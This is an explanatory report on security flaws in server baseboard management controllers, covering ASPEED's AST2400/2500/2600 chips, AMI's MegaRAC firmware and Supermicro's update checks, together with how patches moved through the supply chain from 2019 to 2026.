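Weiss's first draft required developers to switch the protection on, but he revised it the same day so that it was on by default. He kept an option to leave Super I/O enabled, because some systems need it, and warned that this lets the host read the BMC's entire address space. The host may therefore still be able to read the BMC's memory on a patched server if its maker chose that option.

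### Why each maker had to repair its own servers

Jeffery and colleagues confirmed the flaw in OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's firmware, on hosts with x86 and IBM POWER processors. They saw no reason other kinds of host would be safe. They did not investigate any other management chips.

ASPEED had probably shipped more than ten million AST2400 and AST2500 chips by the time the flaw became public. This estimate assumes that yearly sales only held at the level ASPEED expected for 2016, which gives about 17 million server chips from 2015 to 2018, and that a third of those were older designs. Nobody has published a count of how many of the AST2400 and AST2500 chips were in servers with open bridges.

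ASPEED couldn't repair these servers with one update. It sells chips to manufacturers and has no way to install software on the finished machines. It also wouldn't know which bridges to close, since that depends on what else each board uses them for. OpenBMC therefore left the decision to the maintainers of each server model. Some models also needed changes to the host's start-up firmware, which often comes from a different company.

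Even IBM, whose engineers found the flaw, had to fix many of its own systems. Sunitha Harish's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE 2019-6260* lists 14 affected models and six levels of fixed firmware, some in several variants. One fixed version was built on 3 May 2019, more than three months after the flaw was made public. The affected models include the AC922, which was used in Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

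GIGABYTE used firmware from two suppliers on the same family of ASPEED chips. For servers with AMI's firmware, it planned to release a corrected BMC version on 1 April 2019, with the matching host updates due between late March and mid-April. For servers with firmware from Vertiv, the owner of Avocent, it had "No schedule yet". The Vertiv group included machines with Intel's first Xeon Scalable processors, which had been on sale for less than two years. Two customers with the same ASPEED chip could have waited very different lengths of time, depending on which firmware supplier GIGABYTE had chosen for their servers.

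The flaw also affected some HPE servers. HPE (2020) listed Cloudline servers with AMI firmware as affected and gave 30 April 2019 as the date of the corrected firmware for one model, the CL2100 Gen10. Cloudline was a separate line from ProLiant. A buyer who knew only that HPE makes its own management chips would have wrongly assumed these servers were unaffected.

Some of the advisories were confusing. NetApp (2019), a maker of storage systems, warned customers about "ASPEED BMC firmware through 2.6". The people who found the flaw had given 2.6 as a version of OpenBMC, which ASPEED doesn't publish. A customer with AMI firmware on an AST2500 could have read the warning, seen that the firmware's version number was above 2.6 and concluded that the server was safe.

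### Quanta's servers in 2021

SecurityWeek names Supermicro, IBM, HP and GIGABYTE among the companies that issued advisories when the flaw was disclosed. An advisory at least tells customers to check, though it doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Supermicro, for instance, listed X10 and X11 products as affected and promised more information once it had worked on fixes with ASPEED.

Quanta's customers had less information. In 2021, researchers at Eclypsium, a US firmware security company, obtained a QuantaGrid D52B server and installed the newest firmware from the website of Quanta's server business. Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* reports that the server had an AST2500 running AMI-based firmware, with the bridges open. From the host, the researchers ran their own code inside the BMC.

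Quanta had released that firmware package on 23 April 2019, three months after the flaw became public. AMI very probably had a corrected version by then, since GIGABYTE had planned to release one three weeks earlier. If so, the correction didn't make it down the supply chain from AMI into Quanta's product. Quanta was one of ASPEED's oldest and largest customers, so small size or inexperience can't explain the omission.

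Eclypsium reported the problem on 7 October 2021. Quanta later told the researchers that it had fixed the firmware and would give the new version to customers privately. Someone who buys such a server second-hand may never receive the fix, and outside researchers can't easily check whether it works.

The case proves that at least one large manufacturer's newest public firmware was still vulnerable 32 months after disclosure, but it doesn't show how common this was. Moore notes that affected chips kept shipping for years after 2019, and each still powers up with the bridges open. But many of those chips must have gone into servers whose firmware closes the bridges. A manufacturer could have checked its servers by running the finders' test tool on one of each model, which is a small job compared with designing a board.

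### How serious the flaw was

Security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, but published scores for this flaw differed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) shows a score of 9.8, or "critical", while IBM gave it 6.7. The people who found the flaw suggested settings that give a score of 8.8. Broadcom's *BSA-2019-785* (2019) lists the 9.8 score alongside a rating of "Low", which was presumably Broadcom's estimate of the risk to its own products.

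All three scores reflect the same damage, complete control of the BMC, but different assumptions about how hard it is to gain that control. The 9.8 comes from the US National Vulnerability Database, whose settings, reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2019-6260*, describe an attacker on the network with no account on any system. That fits only the rare server whose debug port is connected to a network. IBM assumed an attacker who already has full rights on the host, which is the normal case. (IBM also rated the attack as complex, but the formula gives 6.4 with that setting, so either the score or the setting is a mistake.) The finders took a position between these two, treating the link between the host and the BMC as a small network, and admitted that people disagreed about this.

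IBM's assumption is the most realistic for a company that owns and uses its own servers. An attacker has to break into the host first, and one with full rights there can already read the company's data and stop its programs. The bridges also give the attacker a hiding place that survives a reinstall of the operating system, and possibly a route to other machines. Eclypsium points out that operators often give a whole group of BMCs the same password, so an intruder who captures it on one server can log in to the rest.

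There is also no public sign that anyone used the flaw in an attack. According to OpenCVE, it is not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited, and has an estimated 4.2% chance of being exploited in the following month. The first BMC flaw added to that list, in 2025, was in AMI's firmware. Eclypsium wrote that exploits "already exist in the wild", but this probably refers to attack code that anyone can download. Such an attack would leave little trace, so the absence of known attacks is only weak reassurance.

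CVE-2019-6260 remains the clearest example of a single chip design exposing many manufacturers at once. IBM, Supermicro, GIGABYTE, HPE, NetApp and Quanta all had to deal with it, across three families of firmware. Counting ASPEED chips would have overstated the number of exposed servers, because manufacturers could disable the bridges and some had disabled at least one before 2019. Someone assessing a server with an AST2400 or AST2500 needs to know its firmware version and whether Super I/O is on, as well as the chip model.

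### Rented servers and Cloudborne

Requiring full rights on the host does not stop an attacker who rents a whole machine, known as a "bare-metal" server, because those rights come with the rental. When the rental ends, the rental company prepares the machine for another customer.

In a project called Cloudborne, Eclypsium tested whether changes to the BMC would survive this handover. Its researchers rented a Supermicro server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, in a data centre that seemed to have few of them. They noted its serial number, changed a single bit in a harmless place in the BMC firmware, inside a comment, and created an extra BMC account. Then they returned the server and rented others under a different customer account until they got the same one back.

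IBM's clean-up had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. The BMC's root password hadn't changed, and its logs had survived, so a new customer could have learned something about the previous one. A malicious customer could have left working spyware on the server for the next one.

Eclypsium first wrote to IBM on 6 September 2018. Over the following months, IBM acknowledged the report, directed the researchers to its contact forms, and then stopped responding. On 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published, IBM (2019) announced that it would rewrite the firmware of every BMC between customers, erase the logs and generate new passwords. It said it had found no sign of malicious use, and argued that the BMC's small processor and memory make such attacks difficult and that each customer's BMCs have their own private network.

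IBM rated the problem low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium has the better argument about the hardware, because a BMC needs little computing power to read a disk key or restart a server. The private network is a reasonable defence against attacks from one customer's BMC on another's, but it doesn't protect the next customer to use the same machine.

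Cloudborne used an ordinary firmware update, which the BMC accepted, rather than the ASPEED bridges. The researchers didn't identify the management chip. The experiment is evidence about how a cloud company cleaned its servers, and the same thing could have happened with another supplier's chip.

A maker can block the Cloudborne method by having the BMC reject any update without a valid signature. But if a bridge is open, a customer can write directly to the firmware storage, bypassing that check. On an AST2400 or AST2500, the cloud company therefore has to either close the bridges and check signatures, or rewrite the firmware after every customer.

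Rewriting the firmware may not remove malicious code if the company relies on the BMC to install the new version, because malicious firmware can fake the update, as the implant in HPE's controllers did. An open bridge would help the defender here, because the *culvert* tool can use it to stop the BMC's processor before overwriting the firmware, so whatever was running there can't interfere. But a careful intruder would close the bridge, and the company would then have to attach a programming device to the flash chip by hand, which is hard to do between customers in a data centre with thousands of servers.

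## 2022 to 2025: flaws in the AMI firmware that many server makers share

Server makers that buy AMI's MegaRAC firmware add their own functions, give it their own name and version number, and install it on their boards, often on an ASPEED chip. Many buyers who depend on ASPEED for the chip therefore also depend on AMI for the software that runs on it. Between 2022 and 2025, two research teams disclosed about two dozen flaws in MegaRAC, and attackers used at least one of them.

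AMI's market share is harder to estimate than ASPEED's. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) lists 17 companies that have used MegaRAC, including Nvidia, AMD, Asus, GIGABYTE, Lenovo, Quanta, Huawei and NetApp. Dell and HPE are also listed, although both have their own firmware for their standard servers. A company is listed even if only one of its products has used MegaRAC, so the list is weak evidence of how many servers run it. Eclypsium calls AMI the world's leading supplier of this kind of firmware. In 2022 it said that MegaRAC was in "hundreds of thousands" of servers, and in 2023 it said millions of devices. Both figures appear to be rough estimates.

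### The stolen source code

Eclypsium's research began with stolen files. In 2021 the ransomware group RansomEXX took 112 gigabytes of data from GIGABYTE, according to TechSpot. The Record reported that the data included AMI source code, which GIGABYTE had because it was AMI's supply-chain partner.

Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022, when the files had been on the attackers' website for more than a year. Perhaps nobody else had managed to open them. The second part of Eclypsium's *BMC&C*, published in July 2023, explains that the attackers had forgotten to link to the last piece of the archive. All the visible pieces were the same size, but the last one is normally smaller. Eclypsium's researchers guessed the name of the missing file and downloaded it over a connection that kept failing. They then searched the code for flaws, reasoning that criminals might be doing the same.

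The leak made this work easier, but AMI could not have protected its customers by keeping the code secret. MegaRAC's firmware images aren't encrypted, and Eclypsium concedes that anyone can take them apart and find the same flaws. Nvidia's researchers did roughly that without source code, and found more flaws than Eclypsium did.

### Eight flaws in three disclosures

Most of the flaws Eclypsium found were in MegaRAC's version of Redfish, a standard web interface that lets administrators and their programs manage servers. Redfish succeeded IPMI, though most BMCs still support both. The scores are CVSS ratings.

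| Disclosed | Flaw | What it allowed | What the attacker needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Command injection (CVE-2022-40259) | Full control of the BMC | An account with even the lowest access level | 9.9 |
| December 2022 | Default password (CVE-2022-40242) | Full control of the BMC | Network access, and a server where the account was active | 8.3 |
| December 2022 | User enumeration (CVE-2022-2827) | Finding out which account names exist | Network access | 7.5 |
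| January 2023 | Faulty password reset (CVE-2022-26872) | Choosing a new password for someone else's account | The account name, and a reset in progress | 8.3 |
| January 2023 | Weak password storage (CVE-2022-40258) | Cracking stolen passwords faster | A stolen password file | 5.3 |
| July 2023 | Login bypass (CVE-2023-34329) | Acting as an administrator | Network access, and a server with a password-free internal interface | 9.1 |
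| July 2023 | Code injection (CVE-2023-34330) | Running any program on the BMC | Access from the host, and on some servers a BMC login as well | 8.2 |
| March 2025 | Login bypass (CVE-2024-54085) | Acting as an administrator | Network access | 10.0 |

The default password was the simplest of the first five flaws. The researchers found its scrambled form in the firmware, cracked it, and discovered that people had been mentioning the password online since 2014. In the command injection flaw, MegaRAC passed part of a Redfish request to the BMC's command line without checking it properly, so a user with almost no privileges could run commands with full privileges.

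MegaRAC also contained an outdated version of qDecoder, an open-source library for handling web requests. qDecoder's developers had fixed a known flaw in June 2022, but the MegaRAC version that Eclypsium tested lacked the fix. AMI itself relies on code from other developers, and its customers can't easily see which versions it uses.

In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed two more flaws. The host can send Redfish requests to the BMC over an internal connection, and MegaRAC let server makers choose whether such requests needed a password. If they required none, the BMC checked whether a request came from the host by reading the request's headers, the labelled lines of information at the top of a web message. The sender writes those lines, so someone elsewhere on the network could make a request look internal.

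The second July flaw was a developer tool that could load new code into the Redfish service of a running BMC. AMI had left it on by default. An attacker who combined the two flaws could run any program on the BMC over the network, without an account. Eclypsium gave the combination a score of 10.

Eclypsium's Vlad Babkin demonstrated what this could do to a server. His program, about three lines long, shut the host down every ten seconds. Even someone at the rack with a monitor couldn't have started it normally. He didn't block the BMC's network connection, but said an attacker easily could, and the owner would then have to rewrite the firmware chip by hand. Babkin pointed out that this kind of sabotage isn't specific to MegaRAC, because every BMC can turn its host off.

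The evidence that attackers could cause physical damage is weaker. Eclypsium cites other researchers who destroyed two Intel Xeon processors by applying 2.84 volts to parts rated for 1.52. An attacker who controls the BMC might be able to do this remotely, depending on how the board controls its voltage.

### The login bypass of 2025

AMI fixed the 2023 login bypass, but a very similar flaw, CVE-2024-54085, later turned up in the same part of MegaRAC. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* leaves open whether the fix was incomplete or another change caused the new flaw.

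MegaRAC's web server passes each request to a separate program that handles Redfish, and adds a header giving the BMC address at which the request arrived. If that address is the internal connection's, and that connection doesn't require a password, the Redfish program skips the login.

The two programs mishandled requests that already contained such a header. The web server kept the sender's text and added the true address after it, but the Redfish program read only the first part. An attacker could therefore supply the internal address, which has a default value, and create an administrator account on the BMC. Babkin called the flaw one of the easiest bugs to exploit.

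The flaw gives an attacker access to the administrator's web interface, which is enough to control the host and turn off its secure boot. It doesn't provide a command line on the BMC's own Linux system, but an attacker could run programs there by combining it with another MegaRAC flaw that the server's owner hadn't patched.

AMI scored the flaw at 10.0, the maximum. Eclypsium also gave it 10.0 for servers whose Redfish interface is on the public internet, but 9.4 for those an attacker can reach only from a neighbouring network. There was much less disagreement than over the 2019 ASPEED flaw, because an attacker didn't need to break into the host first.

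Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on three products, with different amounts of testing:

- HPE Cray XD670, a GPU server: two firmware versions on a physical machine and in an emulator, and a third in the emulator only.
- Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U, a rack server: one firmware version in the emulator.
- An unnamed ASRock Rack device: by examining the code, without running it.

The full list of affected products is longer. GIGABYTE, Lenovo and Asus published fixes for other products, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists nine NetApp products in its vulnerability database. Eclypsium estimated that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers.

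The XD670 is the most relevant of the three for AI. Unlike HPE's ProLiant servers, this Cray model has AMI's firmware, so it almost certainly doesn't have HPE's own chip. The difference confused some customers. On HPE's support forum, erjimenez (2025) asked whether the flaw affected the iLO 4 and iLO 5 controllers and was told that HPE's documents mentioned the Cray controller but not iLO.

To estimate how many servers attackers could reach directly, Eclypsium used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found roughly 1,000 MegaRAC systems. A search a few months later found 1,200 to 1,400, though some were labeled as honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In a much wider scan in 2026, Moore classified 22% of responding hosts as decoys. The Shodan searches also did not test whether each system still had the flaw.

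But these searches miss nearly all the servers in data centres, whose BMCs are usually on closed networks. Babkin assumed that a medium-sized data centre has at least 50,000 servers, and said that anywhere from none to all of them might run MegaRAC. An attacker who takes over one administrator's computer may be able to reach every BMC on such a network, and could then use the flaw on a thousand servers as easily as on one.

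### The first BMC flaw in the US catalogue

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, citing "evidence of active exploitation". US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix or other protection, or stop using the product. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

Attackers had already exploited another BMC flaw, in HPE's iLO, in 2017 and 2018, according to Moore's history. That was years before CISA started the catalogue. The AMI flaw's entry is still good evidence that someone exploited it, because CISA checks reports of attacks before it adds a vulnerability.

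Much less is known about the attacks. A week after the listing, host Paul Asadoorian said in Eclypsium's podcast episode about the flaw, *BTS #54* (2025), that no definitive evidence pointed to any group or country. He mentioned several Chinese hacking groups as candidates, but he got their names from a language model, so they shouldn't count as an attribution. He also didn't know what the attackers had done after getting in.

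Babkin had two possible explanations for why a BMC flaw took so long to reach the catalogue. The first is that large operators usually keep BMCs away from ordinary networks, and earlier flaws took more skill to exploit. The second is that earlier attacks went unnoticed, which is plausible because security software normally runs on the host and doesn't monitor activity inside the BMC.

### How the patch reached server makers

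AMI sent the corrected code to server makers, who had to merge it with their own changes, test it on each model and publish new firmware. The table shows the number of days after AMI's public announcement.

| Company or agency | What happened | Date in 2025 | Days from AMI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | Date on the fixed Cray XD670 firmware | 29 January | 41 before |
| AMI | Announced the flaw and its patch | 11 March | 0 |
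| HPE | Published a security bulletin | 11 March | 0 |
| Lenovo | Released a patch | 17 April | 37 |
| Asus | Announced fixes for four motherboards | 23 April | 43 |
| GIGABYTE | Listed fixed firmware versions | 25 April | 45 |
| CISA | Listed the flaw as exploited | 25 June | 106 |
| US federal agencies | Deadline to act | 16 July | 127 |

HPE was fastest because it had a head start. AMI's record of the flaw, *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), dates the CVE number to 28 November 2024, so AMI must have known about the flaw by then. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates HPE's firmware to January. If that is right, AMI gave HPE the fix well before the announcement. Eclypsium had tested an HPE server, so HPE also had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

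Some of the other dates are less certain. TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* dates HPE's bulletin to 20 March, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) had already reported it on 12 March. The Lenovo date comes from Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), but The Hacker News reported in March that Lenovo's updates were already out. Lenovo may have fixed some products earlier than others. The Asus files were dated 12 to 28 March, but Toulas (2025) reported the announcement only on 23 April. Asus may have finished the work within about two weeks and then taken almost another month to tell customers.

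Five or six weeks is fairly quick for firmware that passes through two companies. Quanta's newest public firmware was still vulnerable 32 months after the 2019 flaw. Fixes for AMI's own 2022 flaws also took longer in some cases. Nvidia planned its update for May 2023, five months after the disclosure, and the French computer maker Eviden (2025) was still revising its bulletin on those and later AMI flaws in June 2025. Lenovo, Asus and GIGABYTE had all released something at least two months before CISA's listing, but they were partly lucky, since attackers could have started in March.

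### How operators find and install the fix

There seem to be no public figures for how long operators then took to install the fix. They first had to find out which of their servers had the flaw, and version numbers did not reliably show this. AMI fixed it in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5, while HPE's fixed version was 1.19. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four different fixed versions, depending on the ASPEED chip and the type of board. By that list, version 12.61.20 would contain the fix on an Arm server with an AST2500 but lack it on an AST2500 board with a VGA port.

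Babkin advised testing each BMC by attempting the bypass, because no other method gives a precise answer. Eclypsium published a tool for this on 2 July 2025, a week after CISA's listing. It had held back such tools earlier so that attackers couldn't use them before owners had patched. The tests for the 2023 and 2025 login bypasses differ in only one line, which shows how similar the two flaws are.

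Some customers get their updates through another company. The German server supplier Thomas-Krenn tests firmware on its own systems before offering it for download, according to its *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*. Customers who don't want to wait can download the newest version directly from the board maker, without that extra testing.

Installing the update requires downtime, and many operators are reluctant to touch a BMC that works. Babkin had never seen a BMC that updates itself. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of data centres, described how it handled earlier BMC flaws. It asked Quanta to check the firmware on some of its servers, learned that certain versions were vulnerable, and then tested and installed a patch. Few customers are large enough to get this kind of help from a manufacturer.

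Some servers will never get the patch because their makers no longer support them. New servers can also have the flaw if they left the factory before the fix and then spent months in a warehouse. An AI company that receives thousands of servers at once would have to check their BMC firmware before using them, just when it is under the most pressure to put them into service.

### Nvidia's audit

Nvidia found many more flaws in AMI's firmware than Eclypsium did. Its security researchers Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented 18 of them in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They had come across the first ones while examining an Nvidia product, according to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023).

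Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, published in June 2025, also reports 18 flaws, with nine working exploits, and refers readers to the earlier research. These are very probably the same 18, even though the article describes the work as recent.

Eclypsium had concentrated on Redfish, while Nvidia's team mostly attacked IPMI. One flaw was that MegaRAC compared account names character by character and stopped at the first difference, so its response time revealed how much of a guessed name was right. Once the researchers had a valid name, they could use a weakness in IPMI, known since 2013, to obtain a scrambled version of the password and try to crack it on their own computers. MegaRAC encrypted its password database but also stored the keys next to it.

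Another flaw let an attacker take control before logging in. MegaRAC copied text from a login attempt into a fixed amount of memory without checking whether it would fit, and text that was too long could overwrite the program's instructions about what to do next. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Among other defences, modern operating systems block code from running in memory meant for data and place programs at unpredictable addresses. The firmware that Nvidia examined had neither of these defences.

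The researchers then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the host's start-up settings and got a command line on the host's operating system without a password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but they also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing directly to the host's firmware storage.

Nvidia has good reason to look for such flaws because it sells complete servers as well as GPUs. Its DGX H100, an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs, has a BMC like any other server. If an attacker got in through AMI's code, the customer would probably blame Nvidia, whose name is on the machine. Nvidia says in its article that it evaluates BMC security rigorously even when other companies supply the parts. By building its own exploits, Nvidia could find out which of its products were vulnerable and check whether AMI's patches worked.

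Nvidia gave AMI detailed reports, and AMI prepared patches for all its customers. Nvidia also issued its own CVE numbers so that Nvidia's customers could act before AMI had finished the formal process. Smaller server makers benefited from an audit they could hardly have afforded themselves. This advantage of shared firmware depends on at least one large customer auditing the code. AMI had sold the code for years before Nvidia reported these flaws, some of which were basic.

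### AMI's firmware on another chip

Eclypsium said that, to its knowledge, the 2025 flaw affects only AMI's software. The faulty check is in a Lua script that only compares text, so replacing the ASPEED chip with a Nuvoton chip while keeping AMI's firmware would not have removed the flaw. GIGABYTE had to fix it on both the AST2500 and the AST2600, whereas the 2019 silicon flaw affected only the AST2500.

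Some of Nvidia's findings depend more on the hardware, because an attacker injecting machine code has to write it for the right processor and memory layout. Changing the chip would still leave the mistake in AMI's code, so the attacker would only have to adapt the exploit.

A server maker could have avoided the 2025 flaw by keeping the ASPEED chip and replacing AMI's firmware. Supermicro, which uses ASPEED chips with non-AMI firmware on at least some boards, probably avoided it this way. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) responds to the AMI advisory that covered this flaw, but lists only a separate problem in the host's start-up firmware. Dell said its servers were unaffected because they use its own iDRAC, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*, though Eclypsium had found MegaRAC in some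 Dell switches.

Buying from several brands therefore gives less protection than it seems. GIGABYTE and Quanta have both sold servers with AMI firmware on an AST2500, so a customer who bought from both could have had the 2019 flaw and AMI's flaws in servers from each. Splitting the order between GIGABYTE and Supermicro would have limited the damage from AMI's mistakes but not from ASPEED's.

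## 2021 to 2026: whether the chip can prove what firmware it runs

Operators normally confirm that a BMC has been patched by checking the version number it reports. Firmware installed by an intruder can report a false version, and the AST2500 has no built-in check to stop such firmware from starting. ASPEED added such a check to the AST2600. It also sells a separate chip that protects firmware across the server, and it built an open security design called Caliptra into the AST2700. How much these features protect a particular server depends mostly on the server maker.

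### Secure boot on the AST2600

The server maker signs its firmware with a private key that only it knows. The chip needs only the matching public key to check the signature, and nobody can use that key to make new signatures. The documentation of U-Boot, an open-source start-up program, describes this scheme.

OpenBMC had no secure boot for ASPEED chips when the AST2600 came out. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, proposed a design that IBM then built for its Power10 servers. The BMC starts in this order:

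1. When power arrives, permanent code in the chip copies the first loader, a small part of U-Boot, from flash storage into the chip's internal memory. It checks the copy with a public key in "one-time memory", which the server maker can write to but never erase.
2. The first loader contains a second public key. It uses this key to check the full version of U-Boot, then starts it.
3. U-Boot checks the Linux kernel, the small file system that Linux needs at start-up, and a description of the board's hardware. Then it starts Linux.

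An intruder who rewrites the flash can't change the permanent code or the one-time memory, so an altered first loader fails the first check. The BMC should then start from a backup copy of the firmware. If the intruder has altered the backup too, the BMC won't start at all.

The chain in Engel's design ends with Linux and its initial file system. If programs such as the login page are stored elsewhere in the flash, the maker has to add another check to cover them.

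ASPEED had its own proprietary software for the later steps but abandoned it, and OpenBMC developers removed the last remnants of it in August 2022. ASPEED's start-up code now relies on standard U-Boot functions, a change that Engel's page credits partly to the IBM design. Outsiders can therefore read the basic code for steps 2 and 3, although a server maker may have changed it. The circuits behind step 1 remain closed.

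### Who sets the key

In its factory, the server maker writes the key into the one-time memory and turns on secure boot. ASPEED doesn't need to know the private key. *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, a tutorial for firmware developers, warns that this step is irreversible and that a mistake can permanently ruin the board. A maker under time pressure might well leave secure boot off.

If secure boot is left off, the AST2600 starts whatever is in the flash, signed or not, as the AST2500 does. The chip's model number is the same whether secure boot is on or off. OpenBMC's *socsec-sign.bbclass* (2021), the build file that signs the first loader, has signing off by default and leaves the key field empty. The project could not reasonably choose one key for everyone, but a developer who builds AST2600 firmware without changing these settings gets an unsigned loader.

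Outside researchers can't easily find out which makers use the feature. QEMU doesn't emulate the chip's one-time programmable memory, so they have to test a physical board.

A maker can also turn on secure boot with a key that isn't secret. *Create AST2600 OTP image*, a December 2021 discussion among OpenBMC developers, points to a sample private key in the project's public code. The key is convenient for testing, but if a maker used it for a finished server, anyone could sign firmware that the chip would accept.

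In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly found that a Supermicro BMC image accepted signatures from a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which Supermicro had created for testing in 2020. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* lists 25 other models whose firmware contained the same key. Supermicro rejected the report, and later said that additional code checks images against its production keys.

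Binarly had not found the private half of the test key in circulation, so a stranger couldn't simply have used it. But companies tend to guard test keys less carefully than production keys, and this one is valid until 2070. On three other models, Supermicro had used the test key to sign some versions of the first loader itself. The key may therefore be in those boards' one-time memory, where no firmware update could remove it, but Binarly didn't have the hardware to check.

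Buyers who would rather trust their own key have limited options. Engel's design includes an optional memory chip for the keys used to check the later stages. The owner could replace those keys after moving a jumper on the board, but the first loader would still need the server maker's signature.

Even sales material can mislead. Supermicro's *Security Center* page ticks "Silicon Root of Trust" for the X12, H12, X13 and H13 families, but Supermicro lists H12 boards under both the AST2500 and the AST2600. The tick can't refer to the AST2600's secure boot on H12 boards that use the AST2500.

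### Supermicro's update check

A BMC should also check an update before installing it, and Supermicro wrote its own code to do this. Nvidia's security researchers found a flaw in that code, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed the fix, found a similar flaw in other Supermicro firmware, and bypassed the next two fixes.

| Flaw | Fix released | Board tested | What was wrong |
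|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | The update check accepted altered firmware |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | The January fix was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | A second version of the check had a similar flaw |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | The September fix was incomplete and dropped earlier protections |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | The September fix was incomplete |

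All five flaws have the same cause. An update package contains a table that lists the parts of the package the signature covers. Supermicro's code relied on this table before checking that it was genuine. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that an altered table could make the code check genuine data while the BMC installed something else.

An attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. That access already lets the attacker control the host, so the main gain is persistence, because the altered firmware stays after the owner changes the passwords. Supermicro rated the severity of both September 2025 flaws at 7.2, while The Hacker News' *Two New Supermicro BMC Bugs* (2025) gives 6.6 and 6.4. Supermicro knew of no attacks that used them, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a public record of the first flaw, also shows no exploitation.

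The fault was in Supermicro's code. Both test boards have an AST2600, according to Supermicro's *X12STW-F* and *X13SEM-F*. But Supermicro also lists more than a dozen X11 models as affected by CVE-2025-7937, and the X11 generation has the AST2500, so a mistake in the AST2600's circuits couldn't have caused the flaw in those models. There is also no sign that ASPEED supplied the faulty code. A server maker that used the same chip with its own update check would not have had these flaws.

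The AST2600's secure boot should have limited the damage, but on the X13SEM-F it covered only the first loader and U-Boot. Ivanov altered the Linux kernel, and the BMC still ran it. The firmware also accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, so an intruder could have brought back flaws that Supermicro had fixed.

Ivanov replaced the start-up code on the X12STW-F and reports that the replacement ran. A working check in the chip should have rejected it, so secure boot was probably off on that board, even though Supermicro advertises a root of trust for the X12 family.

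The repair took a year. *Broken Trust*, Binarly's slides on the case (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), dates the first bypass to May 2025 and the second to October, a month after the fixes it defeated. Someone who installed every update on the day it came out would have been vulnerable until January 2026. Supermicro's list of boards that need the last fixes includes models from the X11 to the X14 generation, and some of these boards need an intermediate firmware version first.

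Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the final fixes and concluded that they work, with two reservations. First, Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the old, flawed versions still have valid signatures and only other checks prevent a downgrade. Second, on the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary Linux system, where an intruder who controls Linux could skip them. The earlier checks ran in a protected area of the chip, where such an intruder shouldn't be able to interfere with them. Ivanov couldn't see why Supermicro had put the new checks in Linux.

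### The network unit and the protected area

The protected area comes from TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides software into a "Secure" and a "Non-Secure" world. Each memory request is marked Secure or Non-Secure, and the chip should refuse Non-Secure requests for Secure memory. A maker can run Linux in the Non-Secure world and keep signing keys or update checks in the Secure one.

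The AST2600 has a weak point here, which Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues at ETH Zurich found by working from its manual (*Sockeye*, 2025). They developed a language for describing a chip's security rules precisely, and a tool that searches the description for ways to break them. The paper, first posted in October 2025 and later revised, covers eight chips. The AST2600 description ran to about 2,500 lines, and the tool found the problem in nine minutes.

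The chip's network unit can read and write memory without going through the processor. According to the manual, the AST2600 always treats the unit's requests as Secure. If Linux controls the network unit, as one would expect on a BMC, an intruder in Linux could use it to copy or overwrite Secure memory. An attacker must already have taken over the BMC's Linux system to use this route, whereas the 2019 bridges were open to the host.

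Fiedler and colleagues call it "not an exploit per se", because a maker can prevent it by running the network driver in the Secure world, which takes direct control of the unit away from Linux. But the driver handles data from outside, so a bug in it would then be inside the protected area. The team tested the safe configuration with its tool, but its full proofs, which cover any number of steps, are for three other chips.

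The finding also depends on the manual being accurate. The tool reported a similar problem for another chip, the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, but when the team tried it on a real board, the hardware blocked it, so the manual was wrong. The paper doesn't describe such a test for the AST2600.

The critical new vulnerability reported in the paper was in Marvell's ThunderX-1 processor, not ASPEED's chip. Non-Secure software on the ThunderX-1 could change the settings that determine which memory is Secure. Marvell confirmed this, found the same problem in its current OCTEON processors, and issued a fix.

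The AST2600 finding still matters for products that store secrets in the protected area. In January 2024 SecEdge, a US security company, announced a software version of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for the AST2600. A TPM, often a separate chip, stores keys and signs attestation reports. SecEdge's version relies on the AST2600's protected area, so its reports couldn't be trusted if an intruder in Linux could read the signing key. SecEdge may have configured the network unit safely, but customers should ask whether it did.

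### A separate protection chip

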